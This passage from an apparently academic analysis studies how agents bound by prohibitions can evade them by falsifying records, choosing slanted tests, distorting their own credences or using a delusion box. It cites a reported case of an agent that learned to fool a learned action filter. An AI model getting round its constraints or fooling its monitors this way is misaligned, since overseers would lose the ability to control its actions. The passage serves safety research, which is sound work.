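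She also has less to falsify than Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which replaced its reward at every step. She only has to hide the flags, which would appear 48% of the time, and can leave the rest of what she sees accurate. Langlois and Everitt cite a real case of this kind. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent with a learned filter on its actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

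Even a knowledge-seeking agent, which has no consistent reason to use the delusion box for its own sake, may use it to get round a ban. Suppose an experiment would give the agent 3 bits of information, but it may not run the experiment while a warning light is on. The light is on half the time and carries 1 bit of information about something else. If the agent leaves the light alone, it learns 1 bit from the light and an average of 1.5 bits from the experiment. If it uses the box to make the light always look off, it learns nothing from the light but gets all 3 bits from the experiment, which is half a bit more in total.

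### Rules that read a model

Hibbard's remedy was to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. A ban can likewise forbid release if the model assigns too high a probability to contamination. The agent then gains nothing by rigging the sampling line, provided the model accounts for the rigging. But the ban now depends on the model's accuracy, so it matters who maintains the model.

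If the manager maintains the model herself, she can alter it as she altered the record. A separate predictor could maintain it instead, but that predictor needs as input both what she has done and what the laboratory reports. If it receives only a clean report, it will lower its estimate from 0.4 to about 0.077 and allow the release, even if she rigged the line.

A ban can also fail more dangerously than a goal when the designer's specification matches nothing in the agent's model. An agent whose goal has no match has nothing to pursue, but one whose ban has no match finds nothing forbidden and carries on. A designer could guard against this by forbidding everything until the agent finds a match.

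Whether an agent can expect a test to lower its estimate also depends on how it computes that estimate. Conservation of expected evidence rules this out if the agent averages over all the programs it considers possible, but Hibbard's agent uses only the program that best explains its history. Suppose one program puts the chance of contamination at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.9, and their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. The average estimate is 0.54, but the agent uses 0.9. A weak test is equally likely to move the first program's probability up to 0.51 or down to 0.39. If it goes up, the agent's estimate drops to 0.1 and the ban lifts, although the average estimate falls only to about 0.49. If it goes down, the agent's estimate stays at 0.9. The agent therefore expects the test to lower its estimate from 0.9 to 0.5 on average.

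### Learned bans and comfortable beliefs

An agent may have to learn what the ban covers. Suppose the manager has a credence of 0.5 that company policy forbids releasing this kind of batch, and may release it only if that credence is 0.2 or less. If her learning process is unriggable, she can't change her expected credence. That protects an agent with a learned goal, because such an agent averages over the candidate goals. But the manager's permission depends on whether her credence is below a threshold, so she can still choose her questions the way the prosecutor chose his investigation, and bring her credence down to 0.2 in up to 62.5% of cases.

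The models of chosen belief also give different results under a threshold. A slight increase in optimism gave pleasure to the farmer who enjoyed looking forward to a dry summer, and did him almost no harm. But the manager under the ban gains nothing from a slight increase, because moving her credence from 0.4 to 0.3 leaves release forbidden. Moving it to 0.2 is worth 1, and moving it further adds nothing.

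Suppose that distorting her credence by *d* lowers her utility by 10*d*² through effort or discomfort. If she starts at 0.4, she loses 0.4 by moving to the threshold and still gains 0.6 overall. If she starts at 0.6, she would lose 1.6, so she keeps her honest belief and holds the batch. Distorted beliefs would therefore cluster exactly at the threshold, with honest ones well above it.

The manager's goal leaves out the harm, so she has no reason to limit how far she manipulates her credence. The farmer had a reason because she had to farm according to what she believed. The manager would have one only if she used the same credence for some other decision, such as how much insurance to buy.

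### Facts and beliefs

A prohibition can depend on the facts or on the agent's beliefs, though someone might object that only the first kind is a true prohibition. A fact-relative rule forbids the manager to release contaminated goods. If she falsifies a record and then releases a contaminated batch, she breaks that rule whatever she believes at the time. A belief-relative rule forbids her to release goods that she considers too likely to be contaminated, as in Rabin's example of a law against knowingly selling hazardous goods. If that law depends only on her beliefs at the time of sale, and the falsified record has misled her into thinking the goods are safe enough, she hasn't broken it.

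The objection holds for rules that someone else enforces afterwards. If a court will fine her 5 for every contaminated release, she has the same payoffs as the manager who weighs the harm. Altering the record and releasing is then worth −1 to her, so she leaves the record alone.

But if she has to apply the rule herself before she acts, she can rely only on her beliefs about the facts. A rule that tolerates no risk would stop her from releasing any batch unless she was certain it was clean. A rule that tolerates some risk needs a limit on how much, which makes it belief-relative in practice. Its author still has to decide whether it applies to the beliefs she has tonight or the ones she will have tomorrow.

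One clear advantage of belief-relative rules is that an agent can always comply with them. The manager can check her credence and hold the batch if that credence is too high, whereas she could break a fact-relative rule through bad luck.

### The size of the penalty

Another objection is that a prohibition is just a very large penalty, so it adds nothing to the theory of rewards. Rabin's formula supports this. It sets a penalty of 1 for acting above the threshold, which is more than the activity could be worth, and he notes that any other penalty larger than the activity's value would produce the same behaviour. A ban on acting at a high credence is formally a belief-dependent objective whose value drops suddenly at the threshold.

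Whether an agent gains by tampering with its beliefs depends on whether the penalty applies to its credence or to the harm itself, not on the size of the penalty.

| Size of penalty | Value of altering the record and releasing, if the penalty is for releasing at a credence above 0.2 | Value of the same plan, if the penalty is for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −399 |

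Even an infinite penalty for acting when her credence is high would not deter the manager, because she never incurs it. An infinite penalty for harm would deter her, but it would also stop her from releasing any batch with even a 0.1% chance of contamination.

### A second rule against manipulating beliefs

One might also try to close the gap by forbidding the manager to manipulate her beliefs. Rabin's Golden Moral Rule does this for evidence selection, but his proof that it works assumes the agent's penalty depends on the test it actually chose. He also stresses that the agent must be aware of how it influences its beliefs and disapprove of it.

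A manager who has forgotten altering the record sincerely believes that she has a proper one. A second rule that depends on her beliefs when she releases the batch will therefore permit the release, so the false record allows her to go ahead under both rules.

The second rule works better if it applies tonight, when she knows what she is doing. It could forbid any act that she thinks has more than a 0.2 chance of leading to harm. Altering the record has a 0.4 chance, so the rule would forbid it. But the rule would still allow the slanted test that passes 75% of batches, because that test leads to harm only 15% of the time. It could never forbid an honest test, because the ban on releasing already keeps the overall chance of harm after any such test at or below 0.2.

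She could also get around this version with a device that alters the record only some of the time. If she were certain a batch was contaminated, a device that worked one time in five would lead to harm with probability exactly 0.2, which the rule allows.

A simpler version would forbid her to falsify records, however small the risk. This would also rule out the device, as long as she recognises what it does when she switches it on. It wouldn't restrict her choice of tests, so she would need another rule about gathering evidence. Somebody would also have to distinguish falsifying a record from correcting a mistake in it.

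### Result by result

The table compares the main results for goals with their counterparts for prohibitions. In the last column, "proved" means a theorem, "example" means a case worked out in the named source, and "inferred" means a conclusion drawn from the manager's figures or from a result about goals.

| Result for a goal | Under a prohibition | Support for the claim about prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
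| Honest evidence can't shift the average credence | Still true, but the agent can gain by choosing how its credences spread around the threshold | proved by Rabin |
| Free information never makes an agent worse off | Fails if a result can forbid an act that was allowed before | example by Blau |
| An agent that values real outcomes by its present beliefs has no reason to deceive itself | Fails under a ban judged at the time of action; holds if a limit on the plan counts real harm by present beliefs | inferred |
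| A memory that matters only through later acts is useful only as information | Fails, because the memory also determines which acts the agent may choose | inferred |
| Q-learning has no incentive to get round limits on its actions | Holds for limits that depend on state or policy, if the learner has experienced the forbidden act | proved by Langlois and Everitt; inferred for limits on belief |
| A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't consistently use the delusion box | Fails if the rule reads observations and forbids something informative | inferred |
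| A goal defined on a model gives no reason to fake observations | Holds if the model takes account of the agent's actions and the agent can't alter it | inferred |
| Unriggable learning prevents choices that are sure to be worse by every candidate goal | Doesn't stop the agent from choosing evidence that gets it under a threshold | inferred |
| A little optimism always pays | Optimism pays only if it reaches the threshold | inferred |
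| A game with continuous payoffs has an equilibrium | A threshold can leave no equilibrium if the rule concerns a credence about the agent's own act | inferred from the surprise-inspection game |
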